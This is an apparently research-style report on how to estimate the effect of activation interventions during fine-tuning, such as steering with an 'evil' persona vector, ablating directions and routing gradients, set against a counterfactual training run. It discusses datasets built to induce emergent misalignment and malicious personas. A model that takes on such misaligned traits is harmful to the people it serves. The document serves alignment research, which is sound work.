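# The learning counterfactual for activation interventions during training

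## What it means to intervene on activations during training

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, the stored numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. As it processes an input, it also computes intermediate numbers called activations, which differ from one input to the next. Most methods of controlling what a model learns rely on the choice of training examples or of the score that training tries to improve. In other methods, researchers shift, delete or penalize some of the activations while the model trains, then stop intervening, hoping that the finished model has learned some things and not others.

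Claiming that such an activation intervention worked means comparing the finished model, which anyone can test, with a model that may not exist. This second model is the learning counterfactual, which is what the same data, starting weights and optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) would have produced if the activations had been left alone.

### Activations, directions and weight updates

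The experiments mostly use transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of blocks. Between blocks, each token has a vector of numbers, h. Each block takes this vector as input and adds its output to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) follows earlier work in describing the residual stream as the channel through which the layers communicate.

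A single entry of h rarely has a meaning people can name. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of causal methods for studying networks, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) note that readable concepts often correspond to directions, which are weighted combinations of many entries. If v is a vector of length one, the dot product of h and v is the activation's component along v. Much of the work described here assumes that some v represents a trait such as malice or flattery, so that the model's answers tend to show more of the trait when this component is larger.

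The usual way to find such a vector is to subtract averages. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, study an "evil" persona in the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and follow a recipe that Chen and colleagues published in 2025. The model answers a set of questions twice, once under an instruction to be evil and once under a neutral one. A second model grades both answers from 0 to 100, and the researchers keep the pair only if the evil answer scores at least 50 and the neutral one less than 50. At each layer they average the activations over the tokens of the kept answers and take the difference:

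v = mean(h over evil answers) − mean(h over neutral answers)

This method only works if the model can act out the trait when asked. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) also tried traits that their models refused or were unable to act out. No pairs passed the filter for those traits, so they used the pairs with the largest gap in score instead. Two trait vectors built by nominally the same method can therefore come from rather different data.

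Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. To train fewer parameters, researchers often use a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which freezes the original weight matrix W and trains only a correction BA, the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one. Grant and colleagues use adapters of rank 64, so the two matrices share an inner dimension of 64. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) points out, for image generators, that a rank-one correction baᵀ acting on an input z adds the fixed direction b with weight aᵀz. A rank-one adapter is therefore close to a steering vector that a researcher adds by hand, with a strength that depends on the input.

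Each training step runs some examples forward through the model and computes a loss, which for a language model measures how low a probability it assigned to the actual next tokens. A backward pass then computes the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, and the optimizer adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. In the simplest version, the change in the weights is Δθ = −η ∂L/∂θ, where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the learning rate.

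The backward pass also yields ∂L/∂h, the slope with respect to an activation. The optimizer does not update activations, though. They move only because the weights that produce them move, and Grant and colleagues work out by how much. If the loss depended on a single token's activation, the change would be roughly

Δh ≈ −η J Jᵀ ∂L/∂h

where J is the matrix of slopes of h with respect to the weights. In a real transformer the gradients at all the other token positions add terms of their own. So the activation gradient is informative about where h will go, but h need not go there exactly.

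Training is also partly random. A pseudorandom number generator determines the adapter's starting values, the order of the examples and dropout (the random switching-off of units during training). Starting the generator from the same number, called the seed, produces the same sequence of draws. Two runs with the same seed can still differ because low-level arithmetic on parallel hardware can vary.

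### Why anyone would do this

Researchers usually intervene on activations during training because a dataset teaches a wanted trait and an unwanted one together. Riché and colleagues build such datasets on purpose. In one, a model learns from reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The wanted trait is answering in French, and the unwanted trait is emergent misalignment, which is harmful behavior that spreads from narrow training to subjects the training didn't cover. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) set a stricter test by training a model on incorrect financial advice and requiring it to keep giving such advice while behaving well everywhere else.

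The obvious alternative is to delete the bad examples, which is sometimes better. But the same sentences may teach both the unwanted trait and the skill, and Cloud and colleagues add that labels for harmful material are seldom complete, so a filter misses some of it.

One line of reasoning suggests why supplying an unwanted trait during training might stop a model from learning it. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, consider training that maximizes a reward r while penalizing distance from the starting model π₀. The best achievable model gives an answer y to a prompt x a probability proportional to

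π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the reward is a sum of contributions from separate concepts, say accuracy and flattery, then the change in log-probability is a sum of the same contributions. Suppose a vector or a prompt has already made flattery more likely. The flattery part of the reward then has less left to teach, and Bhalla and colleagues call this explaining the concept away. Their derivation assumes that the concepts are statistically independent, and it describes the optimum, which an actual run may not reach. It is a reason to try the methods, not evidence that they work.

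### Adding a vector

Steering replaces the activation at a chosen layer with

h + εv

where ε sets the strength. Take an activation with only two entries, h = (3, 1), and a trait direction v = (1, 0). With ε = 2, the next block receives (5, 1).

People mostly steer finished models, adding a vector to the activations to change the model's answers without changing its weights. Preventative steering adds the vector during fine-tuning, and the vector points *towards* the unwanted trait. Grant and colleagues add the evil vector to the output of block 20 of 28, at every token position, usually with ε = 2. All later blocks, and therefore the loss, depend on the shifted activation. The vector stays fixed while the adapter trains. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training should put less pressure on the weights to produce it.

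The researchers leave the vector out at evaluation, so the model runs without the vector its weights adapted to, a condition it never trained in. Bhalla and colleagues also use the opposite sign, steering against a *wanted* concept during training so that the weights have to learn more of it.

Riché and colleagues' own method, the inoculation adapter, is closely related. They first train an adapter on the unwanted trait alone, then freeze it and attach it while a second adapter learns the task, and finally discard the first adapter. The first adapter's effect on the activations varies with the input, whereas a steering vector adds the same thing everywhere. Inoculation prompting pursues the same aim by including an instruction to misbehave in the training prompts and omitting it from the test prompts. It affects the activations only through the input, so it is related to the methods discussed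 here but is not one of them, and experiments often compare it with them.

### Projecting a direction out

Ablation deletes the part of the activation that lies along chosen directions. With those directions as the columns of a matrix Q, all of length one and at right angles to one another, the operation is

h ← h − QQᵀh

In the two-entry example, (3, 1) becomes (0, 1). Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds this deletion to the model's computation during training. The next block receives nothing along the deleted directions in the forward pass, and the gradient loses the same component in the backward pass before it reaches the earlier weights. The adapter has to fit the data without using those directions at the ablated layer, although later blocks can still write along them.

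The original method chooses the directions by comparing the model's activations before and after ordinary fine-tuning and extracting the main axes of difference. A person or another model then picks out the axes that represent the unwanted concept. Riché and colleagues have a language model rate the relevance of up to five candidate axes at each of three layers, and they ablate the axes that score at least 70 out of 100.

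The projection is removed at evaluation, so the model can use the full space again. An experimenter could instead make the projection permanent. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) shows how to do this by replacing every matrix W that writes into the residual stream with W − ddᵀW, where d is a unit vector along the direction being removed. This edit cannot absorb a constant offset like εv. Because the projection can be either removed or kept, a report on ablation should state whether it evaluated the model with or without it.

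### Penalizing chosen latents

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that represents an activation as a long list of features, called latents, most of which are zero on any given input. Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalize the model for strengthening certain latents, without changing the activations directly.

They select the latents in three stages. First, they run an original model and a copy that fine-tuning has already made misaligned on 44 prompts, and pick the latents whose activations differ most on average between the two. Next, they steer with each candidate to test whether it can induce misbehavior in the original and repair the misaligned copy. Finally, they rank the candidates that pass by the largest effect each can produce within a limit on quality, such as no more than 10% incoherent answers.

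Training then minimizes

L_SFT + λL_block

where L_SFT is the ordinary fine-tuning loss and λ sets the price. For a latent that rises with misalignment, L_block contains the term max(0, z − z_base)², averaged over the tokens of the answers. Here z is the latent's value in the model under training and z_base its value in a frozen copy of the original, reading the same text. If the original has the latent at 1.0, a value of 1.5 costs 0.25 and a value of 0.7 costs nothing. For latents that fall with misalignment the difference runs the other way.

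The penalty changes the loss, and therefore the gradient, but adds nothing to the model's own forward pass. During training, the model is penalized for using a few features and can still use any others to learn the task. The penalty, the autoencoder and the frozen copy are all removed at evaluation. Removing them doesn't change the model's computation, unlike removing a steering vector.

### Changing only the backward pass

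It is also possible to leave the activations and the loss as they are and edit the gradient on its way back. Cloud and colleagues did this in gradient routing. For each training example, a mask m decides which activations let the gradient through:

a ← m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

The function stop returns its input unchanged but blocks the gradient. The mask therefore doesn't affect the value of a or the model's prediction, only which weights learn from the example. A researcher can direct what the model learns from unwanted material into a designated region of the network, then delete that part of the model after training.

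Later variants mask the weight gradients, which makes them borderline cases under the definition used here. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Jones and Anil (2025) let examples from a target domain update only parameters dedicated to that domain. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. When a detector flags an unintended behavior, the algorithm withholds the update from the parameters that will be kept and doubles it for those that will be removed. The doubling keeps the total pressure on the model about the same as it would be without routing.

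Grant and colleagues edit the gradient as a diagnostic, to find out whether its component along the trait direction matters. Write g = −∂L/∂h for the direction in which descent would move the activation, v for the trait vector at length one, and s for the dot product of g and v. At every token and after every block they replace g with one of these:

- g − sv, which removes the component ("neutralize")
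- g − sv − |s|v, which forces it to point away from the trait ("attenuate")
- g − sv + |s|v, which forces it to point towards the trait ("amplify")

With v = (1, 0) and g = (0.4, 0.1), the results are (0, 0.1), (−0.4, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.1). The forward pass never changes, so evaluation only requires switching the edit off.

### How researchers score a trait

A model's trait expression is the mean score that a judge, also a language model, gives to its written answers. Grant and colleagues ask each finished model 20 open-ended questions and sample 10 answers to each, for 200 answers in total. The judge reads a question, an answer and a description of the trait, and responds with an integer from 0 to 100. The researchers score each answer by averaging the possible integers, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, rather than using only the integer it prints. For example, if the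 judge puts a probability of 0.6 on 80 and 0.4 on 90, the score is 84.

Other studies report the percentage of answers that are misaligned. Riché and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it scores above 70 for harmfulness and above 50 for coherence, and they exclude incoherent answers from the total. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also report rates of incoherence and refusal. Scores are not comparable between studies that use different judges or scales.

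A model can get a low trait score even when the intervention has failed. A model that produces gibberish expresses no malice, which is why coherence is scored separately. A model that learned nothing also lacks the unwanted trait, and Riché and colleagues give a learning rate of zero as the extreme case. They therefore also measure the wanted trait, using questions outside the training data.

### Treatment, outcome, counterfactual, estimand

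The vocabulary for judging such methods comes from the study of causes. Mueller and colleagues start from the philosopher David Lewis, on whose account one event depends causally on another if it would have happened given the other and would not have happened without it. In interpretability the standard application is to a finished network. Run it on an input x and record some measure m of the output; run it again with an internal quantity z forced to another value; subtract:

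m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

The "do" marks a value that the experimenter imposes, unlike z₁, which arises without intervention. Both runs use the same weights, so computing the counterfactual requires one more pass through the network.

When an intervention is applied during training, the treatment is its use over the course of training, and the outcome is a property of the finished model, such as its trait expression after the vector is removed. The counterfactual is the outcome of another training run, whose weights may diverge from those of the treated run from the first update onwards. Researchers should state the estimand, the quantity a study sets out to estimate, before they choose a method of estimating it. "Steering reduces malice" is too vague to be an estimand, while "the average reduction in malice score, over seeds, for this model and dataset at ε = 2" is closer.

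A model trained with an intervention can be compared with several other models. Riché and colleagues report three reference points: the model before fine-tuning, a model fine-tuned on a clean version of the data that shows only the wanted trait, and a model fine-tuned on the mixed data with no intervention. Suppose a model trained under steering scores 40 for malice. If it scored 0 before fine-tuning, the whole procedure made it more malicious. If a model trained on the clean data scores 5, steering fell short of what better data would have achieved. If a model trained on the mixed data without the vector scores 90, the vector seems to have prevented much of the malice, but if that model also scores 40, the vector may have done nothing. An experimenter therefore has to decide which model to compare the steered one with, and how many runs of it to use.

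## Writing the claim as a comparison of two training outcomes

Some notation makes the comparison between a treated model and its untreated counterpart easier to state. Let a equal 1 if the intervention is on during training and 0 if it is off. Let s be the training randomness, meaning everything that can differ between two runs of one recipe: starting weights, data order, dropout, sampling and low-level arithmetic. The outcome of a run is

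Y(a, s)

which is some measurement of the model after T training steps, taken with the intervention off in both cases. The data, the optimizer and the rest of the recipe are the same for a = 1 and a = 0.

For a given s, the single-run effect of the intervention is

Y(1, s) − Y(0, s)

and the average effect is the mean of this difference over the distribution of s:

E_s[Y(1, s) − Y(0, s)]

Either can be the estimand, though a claim about one run needs different evidence from a claim about the distribution of runs.

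Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, uses nearly the same notation to compare learned government policies with and without a basic income in a simulated economy. Sharma uses s for the seed and assumes that the seed fixes all the randomness. A seed doesn't always do that, so in this report s means the randomness itself.

Y is also a property of the model, so it is cleanest to define it as the mean score over all the answers the model might give. The score measured on one batch of answers is an estimate of Y, since a second batch from the same model would have a slightly different average.

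The value a = 1 must refer to a single procedure. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, list among the field's standard assumptions that a treatment must not come in several versions under one name. "Steering" alone does not meet this assumption, because each choice of strength, vector, layer and schedule is a different treatment with its own effect. For example, when Grant and colleagues fine-tuned a model on their most malicious dataset, it scored 91.7 for malice without steering, 63.3 with the evil vector at strength 1, 33.3 at strength 2 and 2.8 at strength 9.

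### A model with one parameter

Consider a model with a single weight b, which it outputs whatever the input. The training data pull the output towards a target of 1, and a higher output means more of an unwanted trait. Steering adds a constant c to the output during training, so the output is b + ac. The loss is half the squared error:

L = ½(1 − b − ac)²

The slope of this loss with respect to b is −(1 − b − ac). With a learning rate of 0.1, each training step is therefore

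b ← b + 0.1(1 − b − ac)

and closes a tenth of the remaining gap. If b starts at 0, its value after T steps is

b = (1 − ac)(1 − 0.9^T)

With c = 0.8 and T = 20, the gap in the untreated run starts at 1, and b moves to 0.1, 0.19, then 0.271, and ends at 0.878. In the steered run, c reduces the starting gap to 0.2, so b moves to 0.02, 0.038, then 0.054, and ends at 0.176. At evaluation c is removed and the output is b, so the effect of steering on what the model learned is 0.176 − 0.878, or about −0.70.

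If we instead ablate the output during training, it is 0 whatever b is, so the loss stays at 0.5, its slope with respect to b is zero, and b never changes. With the ablation off at evaluation, the model outputs 0 and the effect is −0.88. Ablation scores better than steering on this measure, but only because it stopped all learning.

Nothing in the example is random yet, so every s gives the same effect. Suppose the starting value b₀ of b varied from run to run. The steering effect would still be −0.70 every time, because b₀ contributes the same amount to both final values and cancels. The ablation effect would vary, because the ablated run stays at b₀ while the untreated run still moves toward 1. It equals −0.878(1 − b₀), which is −1.14, −0.88 and −0.61 for starting values of −0.3, 0 and 0.3. If those three values were equally likely, the average effect would be −0.88, and two runs in three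 would have an effect about 0.26 away from that average.

The example is favorable to steering in that b can replace c exactly, because both are added to the output. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) shows that steering and fine-tuning can express different functions in a transformer. Steering after a block acts on the sum x + F(x), the block's input plus its own contribution, whereas fine-tuning the block's weights changes only F(x). In a real network, what the weights fail to learn may therefore differ from what the vector supplied.

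Steering can also overshoot. With c = 1.5 the output starts above the target, so training lowers b to −0.44. Grant and colleagues seem to have worked in this range. They measured the cosine between the evil vector and the direction in which gradient descent would move the activations, averaged over the training data. It was 0.0122 without steering, which means a push towards malice, and −0.0214 with the vector at strength 2, which means a push away from it. In the toy model the starting loss is lowest at c = 1, exactly where the push changes sign. In their experiment the loss was lowest at a strength of 0.75, and the cosine changed sign between 0.5 and 0.75.

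### Measure, endpoint and evaluation condition

The effect depends on how Y is measured. Grant and colleagues also trained on a version of the malicious data with every answer in capital letters, to test whether steering would leave a harmless habit intact. The vector cut the malice score from 91.9 to 37.5 and the share of capitals from 99.4% to 50.8%. An experimenter who measured only malice would correctly report a fairly successful defense, while one who measured only capitals would correctly report that steering interferes with learning.

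The endpoint T matters just as much. In the one-parameter example the steering effect after T steps is

−0.8(1 − 0.9^T)

which is −0.08 after one step, −0.33 after five, −0.70 after twenty and −0.80 in the limit. None of these is the true effect of which the others are approximations. They are effects on different outcomes, and a study has to say which one it means.

The ranking of two methods can also depend on T. In Grant and colleagues' main experiment, the steered model's malice score rose early and then leveled off, while the score of the model trained with inoculation prompts climbed gradually. After three passes through the data, the scores were close, at 33.3 for steering and 31.6 for inoculation prompting, but at an early checkpoint prompting would have looked clearly better.

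An effect can fade after it appears. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) estimate how much training on a text improves a language model's prediction of that text, and they define the effect separately for each later checkpoint. In the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, every group of texts showed some effect just after the model trained on it. For many groups the effect was no longer statistically detectable by the end of the first pass through the data, and in the smallest model it didn't persist at all.

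Some experimenters train until the loss falls to a chosen level instead of for a fixed number of steps. The intervention then also changes the number of steps T. If both runs in the example stop once the loss is below 0.01, the steered run stops after 4 steps with b at 0.069, and the untreated run after 19 steps with b at 0.865. The effect is −0.80 rather than −0.70. This is a legitimate estimand, but part of the difference comes from the steered model training for fewer steps.

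Leaving the vector on during evaluation in only the treated model would reverse the result. The treated model would output 0.976 and the untreated model 0.878, a difference of +0.10. Leaving it on in both models would give −0.70 again, but only because the example is linear. In a real network, the difference might not stay the same.

The evaluation condition also includes the system prompt. When Grant and colleagues evaluated their defended models under a different system prompt from the one used in training, most of the remaining malice disappeared, so some of what the models had learned was evidently tied to the training context. A score of 33.3 therefore describes the steered model under one system prompt, and a statement of the effect should specify that prompt.

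### Three quantities that can pass for the effect

Several other numbers are easier to obtain than Y(1, s) − Y(0, s), and it is tempting to report one of them in its place. Two of them come straight out of the example:

| Quantity | Steering | Ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on learning, Y(1, s) − Y(0, s) | −0.70 | −0.88 |
| Before-and-after change in the treated run | +0.18 | 0 |
| Change from applying the intervention to the untreated model at test time | +0.80 | −0.88 |

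The before-and-after change needs only the treated run. In the steering column it has the wrong sign: the model ended with more of the trait than it began with, even though steering prevented most of what it would otherwise have learned. In the ablation column nothing changed, and yet the effect is large. The two quantities are related by an identity. If Y₀ is the score before training,

Y(1, s) − Y₀ = [Y(1, s) − Y(0, s)] + [Y(0, s) − Y₀]

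or, in numbers, 0.18 = −0.70 + 0.88. Reading the left side as the effect assumes that the last bracket is zero, i.e. that ordinary training would have left the trait where it was. That is an odd assumption to make about a dataset chosen because it teaches the trait.

A common test in memorization research takes a similar shortcut. It counts a text as memorized if the model can complete it from its opening words. Lesci and colleagues point out that this implicitly sets the counterfactual to zero, which assumes the model could never have completed the text without training on it. That may be reasonable for a long and complex string, but the test also counts a short or simple string as memorized when the model could have guessed it.

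The effect of an intervention during training should be measured against the same model trained without it, rather than against the model before training. The model before training is in some sense the same model, but Imbens and Rubin, in *Causal Inference for Statistics, Social, and Biomedical Sciences*, define the same object at a different time as a different unit. The choice of control also changes the measured effect in practice. In one case, single inoculation prompts lowered an already malicious model's score by 8.7 points from its starting level, but by only 4.8 points relative to continued training without them.

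Adding the vector to a finished model measures a different effect from adding it during training. The third row of the table gives +0.80 for steering the finished model, while the effect on learning is negative. The two ablation figures agree only because b starts at zero. If b had started at 0.3, ablating the untreated model at test time would change its output by −0.91, while ablating during training would have an effect of −0.61.

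*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes such tests formally. A hard intervention sets one of the network's variables to a constant. A soft intervention replaces the function that computes the variable, for example with one that adds εv to the old activation. Neither changes the weights, so the result doesn't show what the model would have learned from another round of training.

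Researchers have a good reason to measure the inference effect first, since they usually pick a vector for preventative steering because it induces the trait in a finished model. But this test serves only to choose candidates. Grant and colleagues used one recipe to build vectors for several traits. The evil vector lowered the malice score by 58 points at its usual strength, while the hallucination vector lowered the hallucination score by only 13, from 99.3 to 86.0.

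The last substitute is a correlation. Researchers can measure how far training moved a model's activations along the trait direction, with no vector present, and check whether models with a larger shift also show more of the trait. This settles little, because in the example the sign of the correlation depends on what varies between the runs. If several steered models are trained with different values of c, each from b = 0, their shift equals their final output, so the correlation is +1. If several untreated models are trained from different starting values, the ones that start higher also finish higher but move less, so the correlation is −1.

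A correlation also doesn't measure the size of an effect. Lowering the learning rate to 0.001 shrinks the steering effect after 20 steps to about −0.016, but the shift and the output of the steered models still correlate perfectly.

In Grant and colleagues' measurements, the activation shift doesn't track the trait closely. Relative to the original model, the untreated model's activations moved by +5.7 along the evil direction, and its malice score was 91.7. The model trained with inoculation prompts moved by +2.2 and scored 31.6, while the steered model moved by −7.0 and scored 33.3. These last two models were about equally malicious, although their activations had moved in opposite directions. The steered model's negative shift fits the overshoot in the toy model, where b ends below zero, but there the trait would have fallen too. In the real model, malice evidently depends on more than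 the activations' position along this vector.

### Estimands for training memory

The closest published definitions come from a different problem. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, survey the ways in which a training step depends on more than the current weights and the current batch. Momentum is the simplest case: the optimizer keeps a running average of past gradients, so two runs with identical weights can take different next steps. They complain that studies tend to change several such sources at once and report a single gain, which leaves it unclear which change was responsible. Their remedy is to state an estimand for each source. For the optimizer's memory it is

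E_s[M(f_T^(carry, s)) − M(f_T^(reset, s))]

where f_T is the model after T steps, M is a score on a fixed evaluation set, and the two runs differ only in whether the optimizer keeps its running averages at a chosen step or sets them to zero. Replace "carry" and "reset" with 1 and 0, write Y for the score, and this is the average effect defined above.

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis train normally up to a chosen step, copy the full training state, and alter one of the two copies. They then train both copies on the same batches for a window of W steps and record an early effect at the end of it. Training continues to step T, where they record a final effect. For momentum, they suggest a window of one to two half-lives. A half-life is the number of steps after which a past gradient counts for half as much, or about 69 steps with a decay rate of 0.99. Interventions on activations, by contrast, usually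 last from the first step to the last, which leaves no separate window. Reporting both an early and a final effect would be just as useful for them, because the answer can depend heavily on the endpoint.

After the window, the two copies may see the batches in different orders, so the final difference for any one seed can reflect both the intervention and the change in data order. Averaging over many seeds can still recover the effect of the intervention, but the individual differences aren't single-run effects in the sense used here, which requires both copies to keep the same s until the end of training.

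Another of their estimands compares ways of ordering the data. Data order is part of the training randomness s, so changing it also changes s. In steering and ablation, by contrast, the vector can be on or off under any data order and any starting weights, and the notation Y(a, s) relies on that independence.

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis also allow a distance between the two models' predictions in place of a difference in scores. A distance can show that the models' predictions differ even when their average scores are equal. But because a distance is never negative, it can't show that the treated model has *less* of a trait.

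### Potential outcomes and structural equations

Statisticians call Y(1, s) and Y(0, s) potential outcomes. Jerzy Neyman introduced the idea in 1923 for randomized experiments, and Donald Rubin extended it to observational data in 1974. Each unit, such as a patient, has one outcome it would show with the treatment and another without it. Because only one of the two happens, Wang and colleagues describe the individual effect as unobservable and causal inference as a missing-data problem. Most studies therefore estimate average effects instead.

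Here the unit is a training recipe together with one value of s. Because a training run is a program, we can run it with the vector, restart it from the same randomness without the vector, and observe both outcomes, which we can't do with a patient. How close this comparison comes to the single-run effect depends on how faithfully we can reproduce s.

The other standard assumptions mostly hold. One unit's treatment must not affect another unit's outcome, as it does when vaccinating one person protects a neighbor. Separate training runs meet this condition unless experimenters use the results of one to tune another. The treatment must also not go to units that would have done better anyway, as in Wang and colleagues' example of a job-training program that attracts the more motivated applicants. An experimenter who sets *a* by hand avoids this problem, but it returns when someone compares their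 own steered model with an untreated model from another group's paper, because the two recipes may differ in other ways that affect the trait.

Judea Pearl's approach starts from equations instead of outcomes. Ibeling and Icard (2023), in *Comparing Causal Frameworks*, give the formal version. A structural causal model has some variables that come from outside and a function that computes each of the others. An intervention replaces the function for one variable with a constant and leaves the rest alone. The potential outcome is the solution of the altered equations with the outside variables held fixed. For a steered training run, s is the outside variable. It determines the starting weights θ₀ and the batches x_t, and the rest follows:

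- h_t = f(x_t, θ_t) + aεv
- θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η ∂L/∂θ_t
- Y = score(θ_T), with the vector off

Solving these with a set to 1 and then to 0, for the same s, gives Y(1, s) and Y(0, s).

Researchers have disputed whether the two approaches are really the same. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) calls them formally equivalent under some common assumptions, and Ibeling and Icard identify those assumptions. One is composition, which means that forcing a variable to the value it would have taken anyway changes nothing else. A training program satisfies this because overwriting the final weights with the same values doesn't change the trait score. So researchers can use whichever notation is convenient.

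The equations help check a proposed comparison because a appears in only one of them. If the treated run also had a lower learning rate, η in the second equation changed too, so the difference in Y is no longer the effect of the vector alone. Steering a finished model changes only the last equation, where the vector enters the scoring and θ_T stays the same.

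## Deciding whether the claim concerns one run or the distribution of runs

Suppose a lab fine-tunes a model with an evil vector switched on, and the finished model is harmless. The lab might claim that this model lacks the trait because of the steering, that steering lowers the trait, or that steering makes bad runs rarer. One of these claims can be true while another is false, and they need different evidence.

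| Claim | Target | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "This model lacks the trait because of the steering" | Single-run effect, Y(1, s) − Y(0, s) | The untreated run from the same s |
| "Steering lowers the trait" | Average effect, E_s[Y(1, s) − Y(0, s)] | The mean of each group of runs |
| "Steering makes bad runs rarer" | Distributional effect | The share of bad runs in each group |

A single-run effect depends on how treated and untreated outcomes are paired, but the average effect does not, because the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means. A lab could therefore estimate the average effect by training twenty steered models and twenty unsteered ones from unrelated seeds. The same holds for distributional effects, which compare the outcomes of one group of runs with those of the other. The share of bad runs is also an average if Y equals 1 for a bad run and 0 for a good one.

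The sample size for a claim about a distribution of runs is the number of runs. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats each seed's training run as the unit of replication and the checkpoints within it as repeated measurements. Likewise, 200 answers from one steered model can estimate that model's score precisely, but the model is still a single draw from the distribution of steered models.

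The distribution of runs covers only one training recipe. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out that the models available to study are not a representative sample of possible models, since companies and researchers built them for their own purposes. An average over seeds for one model and dataset therefore doesn't show what the same vector would do with another model or dataset.

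### Questions about algorithms and questions about models

The same problem arose earlier in pretraining research. Many papers on the language model BERT examined a single released copy, so it was unclear whether their findings came from BERT's design or from quirks of that copy. For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 versions that differed in starting weights and data order. They separate statements about an artifact, meaning one trained model, from statements about the procedure that produced it. For an intervention, they ask whether it reliably has the desired effect or whether the effect depends on one artifact. They aim to estimate the average over random seeds.

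Lesci and colleagues make a similar distinction for memorization. They note that averaging over starting weights and data orders measures how much an architecture memorizes, not how much a particular model does. They measure the second from a single training run by averaging over many texts. This works because, partway through training, the model has trained on some texts and not others, so one run contains both treated and untreated texts. The same method isn't available for steering during training, because a steering vector treats the whole run.

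Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, work out what randomness does to such questions in data attribution, the study of how a model's behavior would change if its training data had been different. They let w be a list of weights, one for each training example, where a weight of zero removes the example. Training on w and measuring the resulting model gives a number f(w), such as its loss on a test question. If someone predicts the value p, the expected squared error over training randomness is

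E[(p − f(w))²] = (p − E[f(w)])² + E[(f(w) − E[f(w)])²]

The term (p − E[f(w)])² is the reducible error, and a good enough method can bring it to zero by predicting the mean. The remaining term, the variance of f(w) between runs, doesn't contain p, so no method of prediction can lower it. Ilyas and Engstrom call it the irreducible error. They conclude that we normally use data attribution to answer questions about algorithms, such as what would happen on average if we trained a new model without this example. We can't use it to work out what this particular model would have been like.

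The same argument applies to steering and ablation if we replace w with the intervention a. Ilyas and Engstrom change only the data, but the algebra requires only that training is random. Suppose a steered model scores 25 for malice and we want to know what its untreated counterpart would have scored. Untreated runs of the same recipe score 30 or 90, equally often. Predicting 70 gives an expected squared error of 1,000, of which 100 is reducible. Predicting the mean, 60, gives 900, and knowing more precisely how often each score occurs won't lower that. The effect on this single run was either −5 or −65, depending on whether its counterpart would have scored 30 or 90.

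Ilyas and Engstrom remove the randomness in what they call single-model attribution. They fix the starting weights, the data order and everything else that could vary, so that f(w) takes one value for each w. The irreducible error is then zero, and an example's effect on this specific model has an exact value. When they remove an example, they keep each batch in its place in the sequence and give that example's loss zero weight. Their method estimates the effect from gradients taken through the whole training run. With an activation intervention, an experimenter with enough compute can instead run the same program again with the vector off.

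Answers about single models are harder to get but more informative, because averaging them over many seeds gives the answer for the algorithm. The average doesn't determine the individual answers, so a method could predict it perfectly and still be wrong about every individual model.

### Changes that leave the average alone

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat training as drawing a model at random from a distribution that the dataset determines. They define a training example's influence as the difference between the distribution of some measurement over runs that include the example and its distribution over runs that don't. They suggest measuring this difference by the shift in the mean, the increase in variance, or the Wasserstein distance. When the measurement is a single number, their version of the Wasserstein distance amounts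 to sorting both groups of runs by that number, pairing them in order, and taking the root mean square of the gaps.

The most influential example can differ depending on which of these measures is used. In a one-dimensional regression problem, removing the point x₃₀ shifted the mean prediction at a test input more than removing any other point. Removing x₃₁ shifted the mean only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run, and x₃₁ was the most influential point by Wasserstein distance. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also predicted which MNIST images of handwritten digits they could remove to lower the variance with little change in the mean, and retraining without those images confirmed the prediction.

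The definition compares two distributions of runs and doesn't depend on what was changed between them, so it can compare training with and without the vector instead of with and without the example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues do not test this extension. They argue that experiments which remove a single example and retrain often look like failures of attribution when they are just noisy, because one example in a large dataset barely changes the distribution. This may be less of a problem for a vector that is on at every step, which will probably change the distribution more.

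Now suppose that every untreated run scores 50 for malice, while treated runs score 0 or 100 equally often. The average effect is zero, so a table of means would not show that the vector does anything. But the variance rises from 0 to 2,500, the Wasserstein distance is 50, and every single-run effect is either −50 or +50. An experimenter who trained one steered model would report that steering either eliminated malice or doubled it, depending on the seed. The method's value depends on how a lab would use it. A lab that trains ten steered models and keeps the best would almost certainly get a harmless one, while a lab that can afford only one run would have a 50% chance.

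Real training runs sometimes split in this way. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), researchers fine-tuned image models to judge whether shapes are the same, using five seeds for each setup. In the two setups that generalized best, most seeds did well on all three unfamiliar test sets, but one seed in one setup and two in the other did much worse on all three. The main results report the median of the five seeds, which doesn't show this gap.

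A distributional measure can show no effect even when steering changes every run. Suppose that half of all seeds score 0 without steering and half score 100, and that steering swaps the two groups' scores. Every run then changes by 100 points, but the distribution of scores stays the same, so the mean and variance don't change and the Wasserstein distance is zero.

### Runs made bad and runs rescued

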